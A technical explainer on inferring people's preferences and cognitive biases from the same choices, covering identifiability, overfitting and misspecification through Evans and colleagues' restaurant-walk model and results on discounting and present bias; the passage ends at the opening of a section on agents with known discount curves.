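# Identifiability and overfitting when many cognitive biases are modelled together

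## What does it mean to infer preferences and biases from the same choices?

Preference inference means trying to work out what people want from what they choose. Economists estimate preferences from decisions such as which car a household buys, in order to predict how people would respond to an untried tax. In machine learning this is called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and searches for the reward that the behaviour appears to be aimed at. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they arrived separately at very similar mathematics. The largest application that they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Cognitive scientists study a version called inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and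 Tenenbaum (2009) proposed as an account of how people understand one another. The observer assumes that a person plans more or less rationally, given what the person believes, and infers the goals and beliefs behind the person's actions.

Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. People don't always choose what would best serve their preferences. Some of these errors are random, and others, called biases here, are systematic and predictable. The convenient assumption is that all errors are random. A learner that allows for biases has to infer both preferences and biases from the same record of behaviour, since both affect what a person does.

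*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. According to CDC's *Adult Smoking Cessation*, 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53.3% tried, but only 8.8% succeeded. A stated wish does not prove a preference, but a model that treated every choice as a preference would classify more than nine in ten of these people as preferring to smoke.

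### From preferences to choices and back

A utility function describes a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. For the smoker, one number might stand for the pleasure of a cigarette and another for good health at sixty. Adding the same amount to every number, or multiplying every number by the same positive factor, does not change which option is best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat this ambiguity as harmless because the order of preference stays the same.

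To predict behaviour the learner also needs a choice rule, which turns utilities into probabilities of action. The usual one is softmax, also known as the logit or Boltzmann rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility of the action)

The parameter α sets how noisy the choices are. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows the person becomes nearly certain to pick the best option. At values in between, the person errs more often when two options are close in value than when they are far apart. Researchers interpret this noise differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in economics the chooser may be perfectly optimal and only look random, because the observer sees only part of what the chooser sees. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits such a model to the choices of AI language models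 playing economic games, and lets α also cover errors in how the chooser evaluates the options.

Softmax noise does not systematically favor any option, so it never gives the worse of two options more than half the probability. This makes it a poor explanation for consistent mistakes. If the smoker values quitting more and only noise leads them to smoke, a year of daily smoking would be extremely unlikely.

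Given a choice rule, the learner can calculate the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices if the person had a particular utility function, particular biases and a particular noise level. Abels and colleagues give an example in which a candidate setting of the model assigns probability 0.3 to the action the player took. That decision contributes a factor of 0.3 to the likelihood of the whole record, which is the product of the factors from all the decisions.

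Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with a prior, which records how plausible each setting was before any choices came in. The result is the posterior:

P(preferences, biases, noise | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences, biases, noise) × P(preferences, biases, noise)

The posterior assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences and biases. For the smoker, it might give substantial probability to "enjoys smoking more than health, no bias", about as much to "cares more about health, but discounts the future steeply", and almost none to "cares more about health, no bias, little noise". To infer preferences alone, the learner sums the posterior over all the bias settings, so uncertainty about the biases carries over to the preferences. In the games that Abels and colleagues studied, a small contribution to a common pot could mean little concern for the other player, short-sighted planning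 or discounting of later benefits, and a bit more of one makes up for a bit less of another. Evans and colleagues applied the same joint inference to discounting and false beliefs, using short stories about people walking to restaurants.

The task is easier when either the preferences or the biases are already known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports reliable recovery of simulated drivers' biases, but it assumes their rewards are known and leaves joint inference to later work. In *More than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) recovered the memory limits of simulated agents from fewer than 100 steps of navigation. In both studies, the researchers had set the agents' true biases.

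### The biases

Hyperbolic discounting weights an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means a steeper drop. The curve falls fast at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as time passes. For example, Evans and colleagues describe a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A smoker who resolves on Sunday to quit on Wednesday, but smokes when Wednesday comes, fits the same pattern. A naive agent does not foresee this change of mind and may keep cigarettes in the house, expecting not to smoke them, while a sophisticated agent foresees it and keeps none there.

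A person may plan well from false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumed this person had full knowledge would conclude that they like walks. Our smoker might likewise underestimate the harm of smoking, or think that nicotine patches do nothing.

Two further biases come from prospect theory, a theory of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Under loss aversion, a loss, measured from some reference point, weighs more than a gain of the same size. A smoker whose reference point is a day with cigarettes will experience quitting as a loss, so the gain in health must be larger than that loss to outweigh it. Under probability weighting, a person makes decisions as if the probabilities were different, typically giving too much weight to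 small ones and too little to large ones. This differs from a false belief, because someone can know the correct risk of lung disease and still give it the wrong weight in a decision.

Confirmation bias in learning means that people revise their expectations more after results that support their choice than after results that count against it. For example, a calming cigarette raises a smoker's opinion of smoking more than a bad cough lowers it. Perseveration is a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its outcome. Abels and colleagues call this "repetition bias" and model it as a bonus on the previous action. The bonus can be negative for players who tend to switch.

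Any of these could help to produce the same cigarette every morning.

### Four different problems

Suppose a learner has a record of the smoker's mornings and a model that includes several biases. The learner's estimate of what the smoker wants may be unreliable for different reasons, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

Some parameters are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind would not narrow them to a single value. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects low offers may dislike unfairness, or may want a reputation for toughness in later rounds. In Clifton's model the decision depends only on the sum of the two motives,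 so no number of games would reveal how much each contributes. Explanations that predict the same choices in every situation observed are called observationally equivalent. The difference still matters, because only the dislike of unfairness remains in a game that both players know is the last. The smoker example has the same problem if the only data are whether the smoker lights up each morning, because mild concern for health and strong concern with steep discounting can predict exactly the same choices.

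Part of this ambiguity remains even when the learner knows the choice rule. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour determines a reward only up to a "potential", roughly a bonus that an agent collects on entering a situation and gives back on leaving it.

A parameter may be identifiable in principle but still estimated imprecisely because there is too little data. If the smoker once spent a week somewhere that sold cigarettes only a day in advance, those seven choices would help estimate discounting, since they separate wanting a cigarette now from wanting one tomorrow. With only seven choices, the posterior would stay wide, but more choices of the same kind would narrow it. Abels and colleagues planned for this by drawing 500 scenarios for each game, running 100 of them ten times and the rest once. Few human volunteers would complete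 that many runs, but the repeats show how noisy the choices are, and the variety of scenarios shows how the player trades one goal against another.

Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model uses its free parameters to fit accidents of the sample and so predicts new choices worse. If the smoker happened to skip a cigarette on three wet Tuesdays, a sufficiently flexible model will fit that coincidence with some combination of biases. The standard check is to fit the model on some choices and test it on others. Abels and colleagues set aside whole scenarios for testing, so that no repeat of a test question could leak into the training data. Their joint model of preferences and biases predicted the held-out choices better than restricted versions and a version with optimal planning. Researchers also use complexity penalties, which require a more flexible model to fit the data better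 before it is preferred.

Held-out testing catches overfitting but can miss a failure of identifiability. If two explanations of the smoker's behaviour predict the same choice every morning, they also predict the same choices next month, so a model can predict the held-out choices perfectly without narrowing down what the smoker wants.

The remaining problem is misspecification, in which none of the models the learner considers contains the true mechanism. Steinhardt and Evans simulated it with a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. One learner assumed that she was optimal apart from softmax noise. Over the first six days, each day she waited moved it further towards the wrong conclusion that she did not care about the task, until it was very confident of this. When she finally did the work, it attributed all her behaviour to high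 noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she did not care. Because Alice is an invented agent, the simulation shows how the error arises but not how often real people's behaviour would cause it.

A good fit also doesn't rule out misspecification. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a standard softmax-type model can rationalise any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The inferred reward is well defined but may not be the agent's own. Steinhardt and Evans give a related example in which someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring jobs predicts the right action 99% of the time.

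### Why the list of biases matters

If a learner's list of biases is too short, it has an omitted bias, one that affects the choices but is missing from the model. The model can then fit the effects of that bias only as noise or as preference. Noise doesn't explain a regular error well, as the smoker's year of slips shows, so the error tends to end up in the utility function. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, observe that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a noisily optimal person, whereas people are often short-sighted or averse to risk.

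Adding more biases to the model removes that error but introduces others. Once the model includes discounting, false beliefs and perseveration, the daily cigarette could come from someone who wants to quit but gives in to temptation, someone who does not know the risk, someone acting out of habit, or someone who just likes smoking. A friend who wanted to help would hide the cigarettes in the first case, explain the risk in the second, break up the routine in the third, and leave the person alone in the fourth. If the recorded choices fit all four explanations, the inference depends largely on the prior.

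Armstrong and Mindermann consider the extreme case, in which a learner rules out no biases. Any reward is then compatible with the behaviour, including the opposite of the true one. They argue that favouring simple explanations does not solve this problem, and conclude that the learner needs assumptions that cannot come from observing behaviour. A list of half a dozen named biases is far narrower than the space they consider, so their result does not rule out using one. But choosing the list already involves an assumption of the kind they describe, since leaving out a bias means treating its effects as either preferences or noise.

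## What happened when discounting and false beliefs were inferred together?

Before 2016, researchers had already modelled planners with false beliefs, and economists had long modelled people who discount hyperbolically. Evans and colleagues put both into one model to see how false beliefs interact with other departures from good planning. They inferred preferences, beliefs and discounting together from a few short walks across a map of restaurants.

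In his 2015 MIT doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans explains that preferences are harder to infer when a person has inaccurate beliefs or plans inefficiently, or even might do so. An observer who knows that a walker wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open can interpret his walk as an attempt to get noodles. If the observer knows only that the walker might think so, the observer also has to consider that he may have wanted whatever he ended up eating.

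### How the model describes a person

The model describes each possible person by five components:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

p(s) is what the person believes about the world before setting out, such as the probability that a shop is open. U is the person's utility function, and Y is their discounting type (none, naive or sophisticated). The constant k sets how steeply the person discounts, and α is the softmax parameter for choice noise. Given all five, the model can calculate the probability of every step the person might take.

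To do so, it needs the expected utility of each step. For a person in situation s considering action a, where the action would happen at delay d from now, this is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The left-hand term is what the action itself brings, discounted for the delay. The right-hand term is the average value of everything that follows, starting from the next situation s′ and the next action a′. Since a′ is the person's own later choice, the formula needs a prediction of how the person will choose, and naive and sophisticated agents differ only in that prediction. If C(s, d) stands for the softmax choice made in situation s by someone who weighs outcomes as if from delay d, then

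naive: a′ ~ C(s′, d + 1)

sophisticated: a′ ~ C(s′, 0)

When predicting its future choices, a naive agent keeps counting the delay d from today, while a sophisticated agent resets it to zero. Both use d = 0 when they act, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly. Setting k = 0 removes the discounting, so the agent plans optimally apart from noise.

To include false beliefs, the model averages expected utility over the states the person thinks possible. The person updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule when they see something new, such as finding a shop shut when they reach it. In this model people can start with wrong beliefs but always learn correctly from what they see, so it cannot represent biases like confirmation bias.

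### Two walks to lunch

The map has two branches of a Donut Store (D1 and D2), a Vegetarian Cafe and a Noodle Shop. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point than D2. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so the model can represent a tempting option, whose benefit comes immediately, and a wholesome one, whose benefit comes afterwards.

One walker, Alice (not the procrastinator of the same name), follows the shortest path to the Vegetarian Cafe until she is beside D2, then eats at D2 instead. This is a poor plan whatever she wants to eat, because she should have kept going if she wanted the cafe and gone to D1 if she wanted a donut. Another walker, Beth, reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

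This example, with invented numbers and no choice noise, shows how the two types of discounting produce these walks. D1 is three steps from the start, and D2 is four steps from the start in another direction. The short route to the cafe takes six steps and passes right beside D2, while the detour takes eight. A donut is worth 10 on arrival. The cafe is worth 28, all of it received one step after arrival, and k = 2.

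At the start, the cafe by the short route is worth 28/(1 + 2×7), or about 1.87, and a donut from D1 is worth 10/(1 + 2×3), or about 1.43. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe. Three steps later she is one step from D2. The donut is now worth 10/3, or 3.33, and the cafe is worth 28/9, or 3.11, so she gets the donut instead. She did not foresee this because she had valued both options from the start, where the donut at D2 was worth only 1.11, less than the cafe's 1.87.

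Beth is sophisticated and has the same utilities. She predicts that when she is beside D2, the donut will be worth 3.33 to her and walking past it 3.11, so she will buy it. The short route would therefore get her a donut worth 1.11 now, which is less than the 1.43 she would get by going straight to D1. She takes the detour because it is worth 28/19, or 1.47, slightly more than D1. Without the detour, she would go to D1.

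### Other explanations for the same walks

The learner sees only the walks, and each has several possible explanations. Alice may have given in to temptation. She may not have known that D1 was open, in which case D2 was the nearest donut she knew of. If the two branches can differ in quality, she may have preferred D2. Or her choices may be very noisy, and she went in by chance.

Beth may have been avoiding temptation. But if the Noodle Shop was closed and she didn't know, she may have been heading there, found it shut, and gone on to the cafe as her second choice. She may also enjoy a longer walk, or her route may reflect random noise in her choices.

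This kind of ambiguity also arises outside toy examples. The economists Strack and Taubinsky report that the choice patterns that would rule out time-consistent preferences are rare in practice.

### What the posterior looks like

Evans and colleagues found the posterior by dividing the range of each continuous component into a grid of values and calculating the probability of the observed walk for every combination. This gives an exact answer for the chosen grid, but each added component multiplies the number of combinations. Five components with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and a sixth would give a million.

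They plotted parts of the result for three cases. For Alice's walk with full knowledge of the restaurants, they inferred that either choice noise is very high or she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donut, or she would not have set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have walked past D2. The probable values therefore lie in a band on the plot of the two utilities where the cafe's utility is somewhat higher.

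For Beth's walk, one plot shows the cafe's utility against k. When the utility is low, no value of k explains the walk well, because she would have gone straight for a donut. When it is very high relative to k, she could have taken the short route safely and had no reason for the detour. In the best explanations, steeper discounting is matched by a stronger liking for the cafe. This is a parameter trade-off, in which a change in one parameter largely cancels a change in another, so the fit hardly changes.

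We can calculate this balance for the invented map. The table shows which cafe values, as multiples of the donut's value, produce each walk when there is no noise.

| Discount constant k | Naive agent ends up at D2 | Sophisticated agent takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 0.5 | 1.80 to 2.00 | never |
| 1 | 2.00 to 2.50 | never |
| 2 | 2.14 to 3.00 | 2.71 to 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.23 to 3.40 | 2.85 to 3.40 |

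If a learner knew that k was 2, it could conclude from Alice's walk that she values the cafe between 2.14 and 3 times as much as a donut. If k could be anything up to 4, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.4. The published plot of Alice's two utilities also understates how uncertain the learner should be about them overall, because Evans and colleagues drew it with her type, k and the noise level held fixed. It shows how the utilities relate to each other for one kind of agent.

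The remaining plot concerns the closed Noodle Shop. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, her walk is most probable when she also likes noodles a lot, since only then would she have tried to go there. If she did not think it was open, her liking for noodles does not affect where she walks, so all values of that utility fit equally well. How much the learner can infer from the walk about her liking for noodles therefore depends on her belief about the shop, which the learner also has to infer.

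### Three lunches

In one case, the same person chooses on three occasions, going to the Donut Store twice and to the Vegetarian Cafe once, by Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) that this person prefers the cafe, whereas a learner that counted choices would infer a preference for donuts.

It can do this because someone who prefers donuts would have little reason to take the detour, whereas someone who prefers the cafe might still lapse and go to the Donut Store. A version of the model without time inconsistency can't explain the donut visits as lapses, so it infers a preference for donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. Because it infers so much noise, it makes only vague predictions about where the person will eat next.

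The result depends on the learner's prior probability of high noise. When Evans and colleagues lowered it, the probability of a preference for the cafe rose above 0.59. If large random errors are plausible, the detour may be one of them, and the two donuts are stronger evidence of the agent's preference. Making such errors less plausible makes temptation a more likely explanation for the detour.

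A probability of 0.59 is a weak conclusion. It corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1, so if the prior favored neither restaurant, the three lunches changed the probability only slightly. The example still shows that allowing for one more bias can reverse the direction of an inference from the same data.

### How people explained the walks

Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the walks. They recruited the subjects through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, an account of the project for its funder, the Future of Life Institute. Kumar explains that the researchers took human judgement as the "gold standard", at least in simple everyday situations, because algorithms for learning preferences were still primitive.

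In the first experiment, 120 subjects in two groups rated explanations of Alice's walk or Beth's on a scale from 1 to 3. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the Vegetarian Cafe. The four explanations were the ones people gave most often in a pilot study where they wrote their own. Subjects gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth. They gave lower ratings to the explanations that the walker wanted variety, liked long walks or just preferred donuts.

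This shows that temptation is a natural explanation when the alternatives have been weakened. Here, the instructions had ruled out ignorance, and the earlier episodes were evidence against a plain preference for donuts.

In the second experiment, subjects saw a single walk, with no earlier episodes and no assurance that the walker was well informed. The two donut branches could differ in quality in Alice's case, and the Noodle Shop was closed in Beth's. Thirty-one subjects explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, all in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into four categories and matched them to settings of the model. For example, they translated "did not know that D1 was open" as the walker giving a probability below 0.15 that D1 was open, and "thought the Noodle Shop was open" as a probability above 0.85 that it was. Few explanations fell outside the categories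 that the model could express.

The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the subjects'. In both cases, false beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation. With samples this small, one person's answer moves a category by about three percentage points, so the match is better evidence of which explanations were common than of their frequencies.

In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three lunches and judged which restaurant the person preferred. Of these subjects, 54% chose the Vegetarian Cafe, and Evans and colleagues compare this figure with the model's 59%. They give a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, which includes an even split. If each person answered once, the usual formula gives plus or minus 14 points. A split of 27 to 23 is about what one would expect if everyone had guessed.

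The two percentages also measure different things. One is the share of people who gave an answer, and the other is how confident a single learner is. If every subject had agreed exactly with the model and then named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have named the cafe. The experiment is weak evidence that people reason as the model does, but it does count against the idea that they simply add up choices, because a large majority should then have said donuts.

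### Why temptation scored below ignorance

The model was built to detect time inconsistency but ranked it below other explanations. Evans and colleagues explain that Alice's and Beth's walks happen only within a narrow range of utilities, so they are fairly improbable even for an agent known to be naive or sophisticated.

The model scores an explanation by fixing the relevant property, such as "Alice is naive", and averaging the probability of the observed walk over all the other settings. This average is a marginal likelihood, which also matters when deciding whether to include a bias in a model. An explanation scores higher when more of its settings lead to the observed walk.

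On the invented map, suppose that the utilities of the donut and the cafe are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A naive agent with k = 2 ends up at D2 for only one pair of utilities in fifteen. For the rest, she either goes straight to D1 or gets to the cafe. An agent with no discounting who has never heard of D1 goes to D2 whenever she prefers the donut, which is half of all pairs. A trip to D2 therefore favours ignorance over naive discounting by more than seven to one, before anything else is considered. Beth's detour is even rarer, occurring for fewer than one pair in fifty with k = 2.

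Temptation scores low because the walk requires finely balanced utilities and the prior spreads its probability evenly over all utilities, so the low score doesn't show that temptation is rare among people. If the learner had already seen Alice choose the cafe twice, much of the probability would shift to utilities that favour the cafe, and temptation would score higher. The human subjects shifted in the same direction between the experiments, though the experiments also differed in whether people rated explanations or wrote them.

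### How far the results go

In a conference talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues said they aimed to show that a learner makes mistakes when it ignores biases, even in simple, uncontrived situations. A few well-chosen walks are enough to show this. But the walks can't show how often such mistakes occur in real behaviour, because the researchers designed each map so that biased and unbiased agents would act differently. On a map with one donut shop at the far end of town, naive and sophisticated agents might walk the same way as unbiased ones.

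Each walk also has only a handful of steps, and most of them are uninformative, because Alice would take the same path towards D2 whether she was aiming for the cafe or the donut. Nearly all the evidence comes from her not going to D1 and from the one turn she makes at the end, so the priors have a large influence.

Those priors were independent and uniform over bounded ranges. The choice of range matters even for a uniform prior. On the invented map, no agent with k below 0.2 behaves like Alice, so a prior capped at 0.2 would rule out temptation in advance. Independence means that, before any choices are observed, knowing how steeply someone discounts gives no information about what they like or believe. This assumption is convenient, but nobody had checked it against real people.

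A uniform prior on beliefs also leaves out what psychologists know about the direction of people's errors. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Most people would pick the first explanation because they know people tend to underestimate how long things take. The missed deadline fits both explanations, so a learner has to get that knowledge from its prior.

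A more basic limitation is that Alice and Beth are drawings on a map, so they have no real preferences to check the inferences against. The experiments can show that the model agrees with human onlookers, but the onlookers might share a mistake. If people are too quick to see temptation in others, a model that matches their judgements will reproduce that error. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, and list alternatives to human judgement and more realistic settings as priorities for later work. According to Kumar, the project planned to use real-world data and compare the inferences with people's own judgements of their preferences. The 2016 paper did not do this. It also did not report a systematic parameter recovery study, which would simulate many agents with known utilities and check whether the model recovers them.

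The paper also doesn't test its models on new choices. It describes the predictions of the model without time inconsistency as vague after the three lunches, but there is no fourth lunch to compare them with. The closest thing to such a test is in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, which uses the example of the procrastinator who leaves a task until the last day. With two days left, a learner that assumes optimal planning apart from noise gives a probability of 0.005 that the work will get done at the last minute, while a learner that allows for naive discounting gives about 0.2. The agent then does the work, so the broader model predicted better, but it still gave the outcome a low probability, and the authors had scripted the agent's behaviour.

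The textbook also adds another bias, represented by a component C in the description of a person, which limits how many steps ahead the person plans. In one example, someone keeps choosing an option that is sure to give chocolate and never tries another that might give champagne. This person may love chocolate, or may plan too few steps ahead to see the benefit of exploring. A learner that assumes optimal planning infers a stronger liking for chocolate the more rounds remain, because exploring is more worthwhile when there are more rounds left. A learner that allows for short-sighted planning can attribute some of the behaviour to that instead.

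A third possibility is that the person thinks champagne is very unlikely. The example rules this out by telling the learner that the person gives champagne a 30% chance. It also tells the learner how much the person would enjoy champagne. The procrastination example fixes how much the person dislikes working and waiting, and assumes that any discounting is naive. The software can represent a person with all these biases at once, but the worked examples stay manageable by letting only a few components vary at a time.

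## Could unlimited data tell the biases apart?

After three lunches, the learner was still unsure what the walker preferred. Suppose it instead has unlimited data and therefore knows the exact probability of every action in every situation it observes. This removes the problems caused by small samples, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the model and the kind of data.

### The identified set

Let π stand for the observed behaviour, meaning those exact probabilities. Let Θ be all the bias settings that the learner allows, and let f(u, θ) be the behaviour that the model predicts for someone with utility function u and bias setting θ. The identified set is

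I(Θ) = {u : f(u, θ) = π for some θ in Θ}

With unlimited data, a utility function remains possible if it fits the behaviour perfectly under at least one allowed setting of the biases. If only one remains, apart from rescalings that don't change the preferences it represents, the data identify the person's preferences.

Adding a bias to the list can leave this set as it was or enlarge it, but can't shrink it. The proof takes two lines:

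1. Take any u in the set for the shorter list, with a setting θ that reproduces π.
2. Keep θ and switch the new bias off. The longer model now makes the same predictions, so u is in its set too.

The proof requires the new bias to have an "off" value, such as k = 0 for discounting. If a learner replaced the assumption k = 0 with k = 0.1, its identified set could move or shrink.

A larger set of candidate utility functions may still be an improvement, because if the list of biases omits a real one, the set may exclude the true utility function. Unlike new biases, new kinds of situation can only remove candidates, because a utility function must fit the behaviour in the new situations as well as the old ones.

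Sometimes adding an unknown to a model does not make it less identifiable. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers players who care to some degree about each other's rewards. Even a learner that knows how altruistic the players are must see them in several different groups to determine what each player wants for themselves. If it does see them in several groups, not knowing their levels of altruism adds no further ambiguity.

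### A payment in five days

Suppose someone is indifferent between 10 now and a promise of 15 in five days. To keep things simple, their utility is just the amount of money, so the learner already knows the preference and only has to explain why the delay reduces the value of the 15 by a third. The person may discount the future, or may doubt that the money will arrive. If they think the chance of payment is p, indifference means that

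p / (1 + 5k) = 2/3

Many pairs of p and k satisfy this equation. The table shows three of them and the amount the person would demand for waiting ten days under each.

| Believed chance of payment p | Discount constant k | Amount demanded at 5 days | Amount demanded at 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Choices about the five-day payment cannot separate these explanations, however many are collected, but adding a single indifference point at ten days does. In general, the person demands 10(1 + kd)/p at delay d. This is linear in d, so indifference points at two different delays determine both p and k.

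This works because the model assumes that doubt is the same at every delay. People might reasonably trust a promise less the further away it is. Suppose that the believed chance of payment is 1/(1 + hd), where h sets how fast trust declines. The person now demands

10 × (1 + hd) × (1 + kd)

Swapping h and k leaves this unchanged. Someone with k = 0.1 and complete trust demands 15 at five days, 20 at ten and 30 at twenty. Someone with h = 0.1 who doesn't discount demands the same amounts. Choices at many delays can reveal the two numbers, but not which is the discounting and which is the doubt. The difference matters because a credible guarantee of payment would make the second person patient but would not affect the first.

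The effect on preferences is clear if the 15 is replaced with a concert ticket whose worth to the person, v, is unknown to the learner. The person is indifferent between 10 now and the ticket in five days. A learner that assumes the person has no biases concludes that v = 10. If it allows k to be anything from 0 to 0.1, v could be anything from 10 to 15. If it also allows a constant p between 2/3 and 1, v could be anything from 10 to 22.5.

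Suppose the learner then finds that the same ticket in ten days is worth 8.57 to the person today. This fixes k at 0.04 and the product of v and p at 12, but the ticket could still be worth anything from 12 to 18. Data from further delays would not help, because v and p always appear multiplied together. If doubt instead grows with delay, starting from complete trust at zero delay, enough different delays reveal what the ticket is worth, even though the learner can't tell h from k. The learner can therefore sometimes learn the preference without separating the two biases.

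### Other causes of delay

Doubt about payment is only one thing that can look like discounting. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, derive the hyperbolic curve from people who are perfectly patient but can't foresee clearly how good or bad future events will be. Each person forms an impression of a future event that is right on average but noisy, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. Knowing this, the person relies partly on the impression and partly on what such events are usually like. If they are usually worth about zero, the average forecast for an event worth u at delay t is

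u / (1 + αt)

Here α is the variance of the noise for one period of delay, divided by the variance in how good such events are. If α = 0.1 per day and a reward five days away is worth 15, people on average expect it to be worth 10, as if they discounted with k = 0.1.

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver who sees a distant pothole. Hitting it would cause a loss of 4 and steering around it a loss of 2, but hitting most potholes causes a loss of only about 1, and the driver can't see this one well. If the driver gives the impression a weight of one tenth, the average estimate of the loss from hitting the pothole is 1.3, which is less than the loss from steering, so the driver hits it. An observer who knew the size of the pothole might conclude that the driver didn't care what happened a few seconds later.

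They then imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows everything else about such people's decisions and fits a standard model of discounting to their choices. The scientist recovers the curve 1/(1 + αt) exactly and mistakes it for impatience. These people even reverse their preferences as a reward approaches, because their forecasts improve.

The exact hyperbola depends on noise variance that grows linearly with delay and on a usual value of zero. If the usual value is 1, then as events get further away, people increasingly underrate an event worth 3 and overrate an event worth 1/2. No discounting curve that falls with delay makes a good event look better from further away, so a learner that knew what the events were worth could tell the two accounts apart. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people will look more patient when they have experience of the kind of choice or more time to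 think. If people wanted to restrict their own future options, that would count against Gabaix and Laibson's account, since their agents have no reason to want this. But naive discounters don't want it either, so the absence of such a wish wouldn't help tell the accounts apart.

Procrastination isn't clear evidence of a bias, because a patient person may put off filing a tax return until a better day for it. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, waiting until the last day did suggest a problem with planning, because the task was equally tedious every day.

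Heidhues and Strack (2021) study how much this matters in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*. They use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler relative of hyperbolic discounting, which applies an ordinary discount factor δ for each period and multiplies everything after today by a further factor β. A person is consistent over time if β = 1 and present-biased if β is below 1. The person has a task with a deadline. In each period, they learn how costly or rewarding it would be to do the task now, and decide whether to do it or wait. These payoffs come from the same distribution every period, which the person knows but the learner doesn't. The learner does know the exact probability that the person finishes in each period, given that they haven't already.

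Heidhues and Strack prove that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β. Someone with many days left may wait for an easier day, but the chance of getting one shrinks as the days run out. A rush at the deadline is therefore not, by itself, evidence of present bias.

They also prove the converse. For any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 that never fall over time, any β, and any δ below 1, some distribution of payoffs makes a person with that β and δ produce exactly those probabilities, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. We therefore can't infer anything from the data about how present-biased the person is.

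A two-day chore shows how this happens. Two people each have to do the chore today or tomorrow. The first is unbiased, and her chore takes 1 unit of effort on a quarter of days and 3 on the rest. Tomorrow's expected effort is 2.5, so she does the chore today only if it takes 1. The second has β = 0.6, and her chore takes 1 unit on a quarter of days, 2 on another quarter and 4 on the remaining half. Tomorrow's expected effort is 2.75, which her bias reduces to 1.65, so she too does the chore today only if it takes 1. Each finishes today with probability 1/4 and otherwise tomorrow. Because the learner's data don't include effort, they don't show that the second person puts the chore off when it takes 2 units, even though she can expect it to take more tomorrow.

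The problem arises even with common distributions. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 0.8. Their daily costs follow log-normal distributions, which are bell-like with a long upper tail, and the two distributions have somewhat different parameters. The two people's probabilities of paying differ by less than 0.5% on every day.

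Heidhues and Strack warn against concluding that nobody can ever measure present bias. Their theorems cover the timing of a single task, and the proofs of the converse leave out people who only partly foresee their own bias. The result also changes if the learner can observe what the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. In an example with an unbiased person and five periods, these observations fit any β between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the learner correctly assumes δ = 1. With twenty periods, the range is narrow if the learner makes that assumption, but a β of 0.84 still fits if the learner does not.

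### When the learner already knows the bias

So far the problem has been not knowing how biased the person is. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) find that even a learner that knows the person's discount curve exactly may be unable to infer what the person wants.

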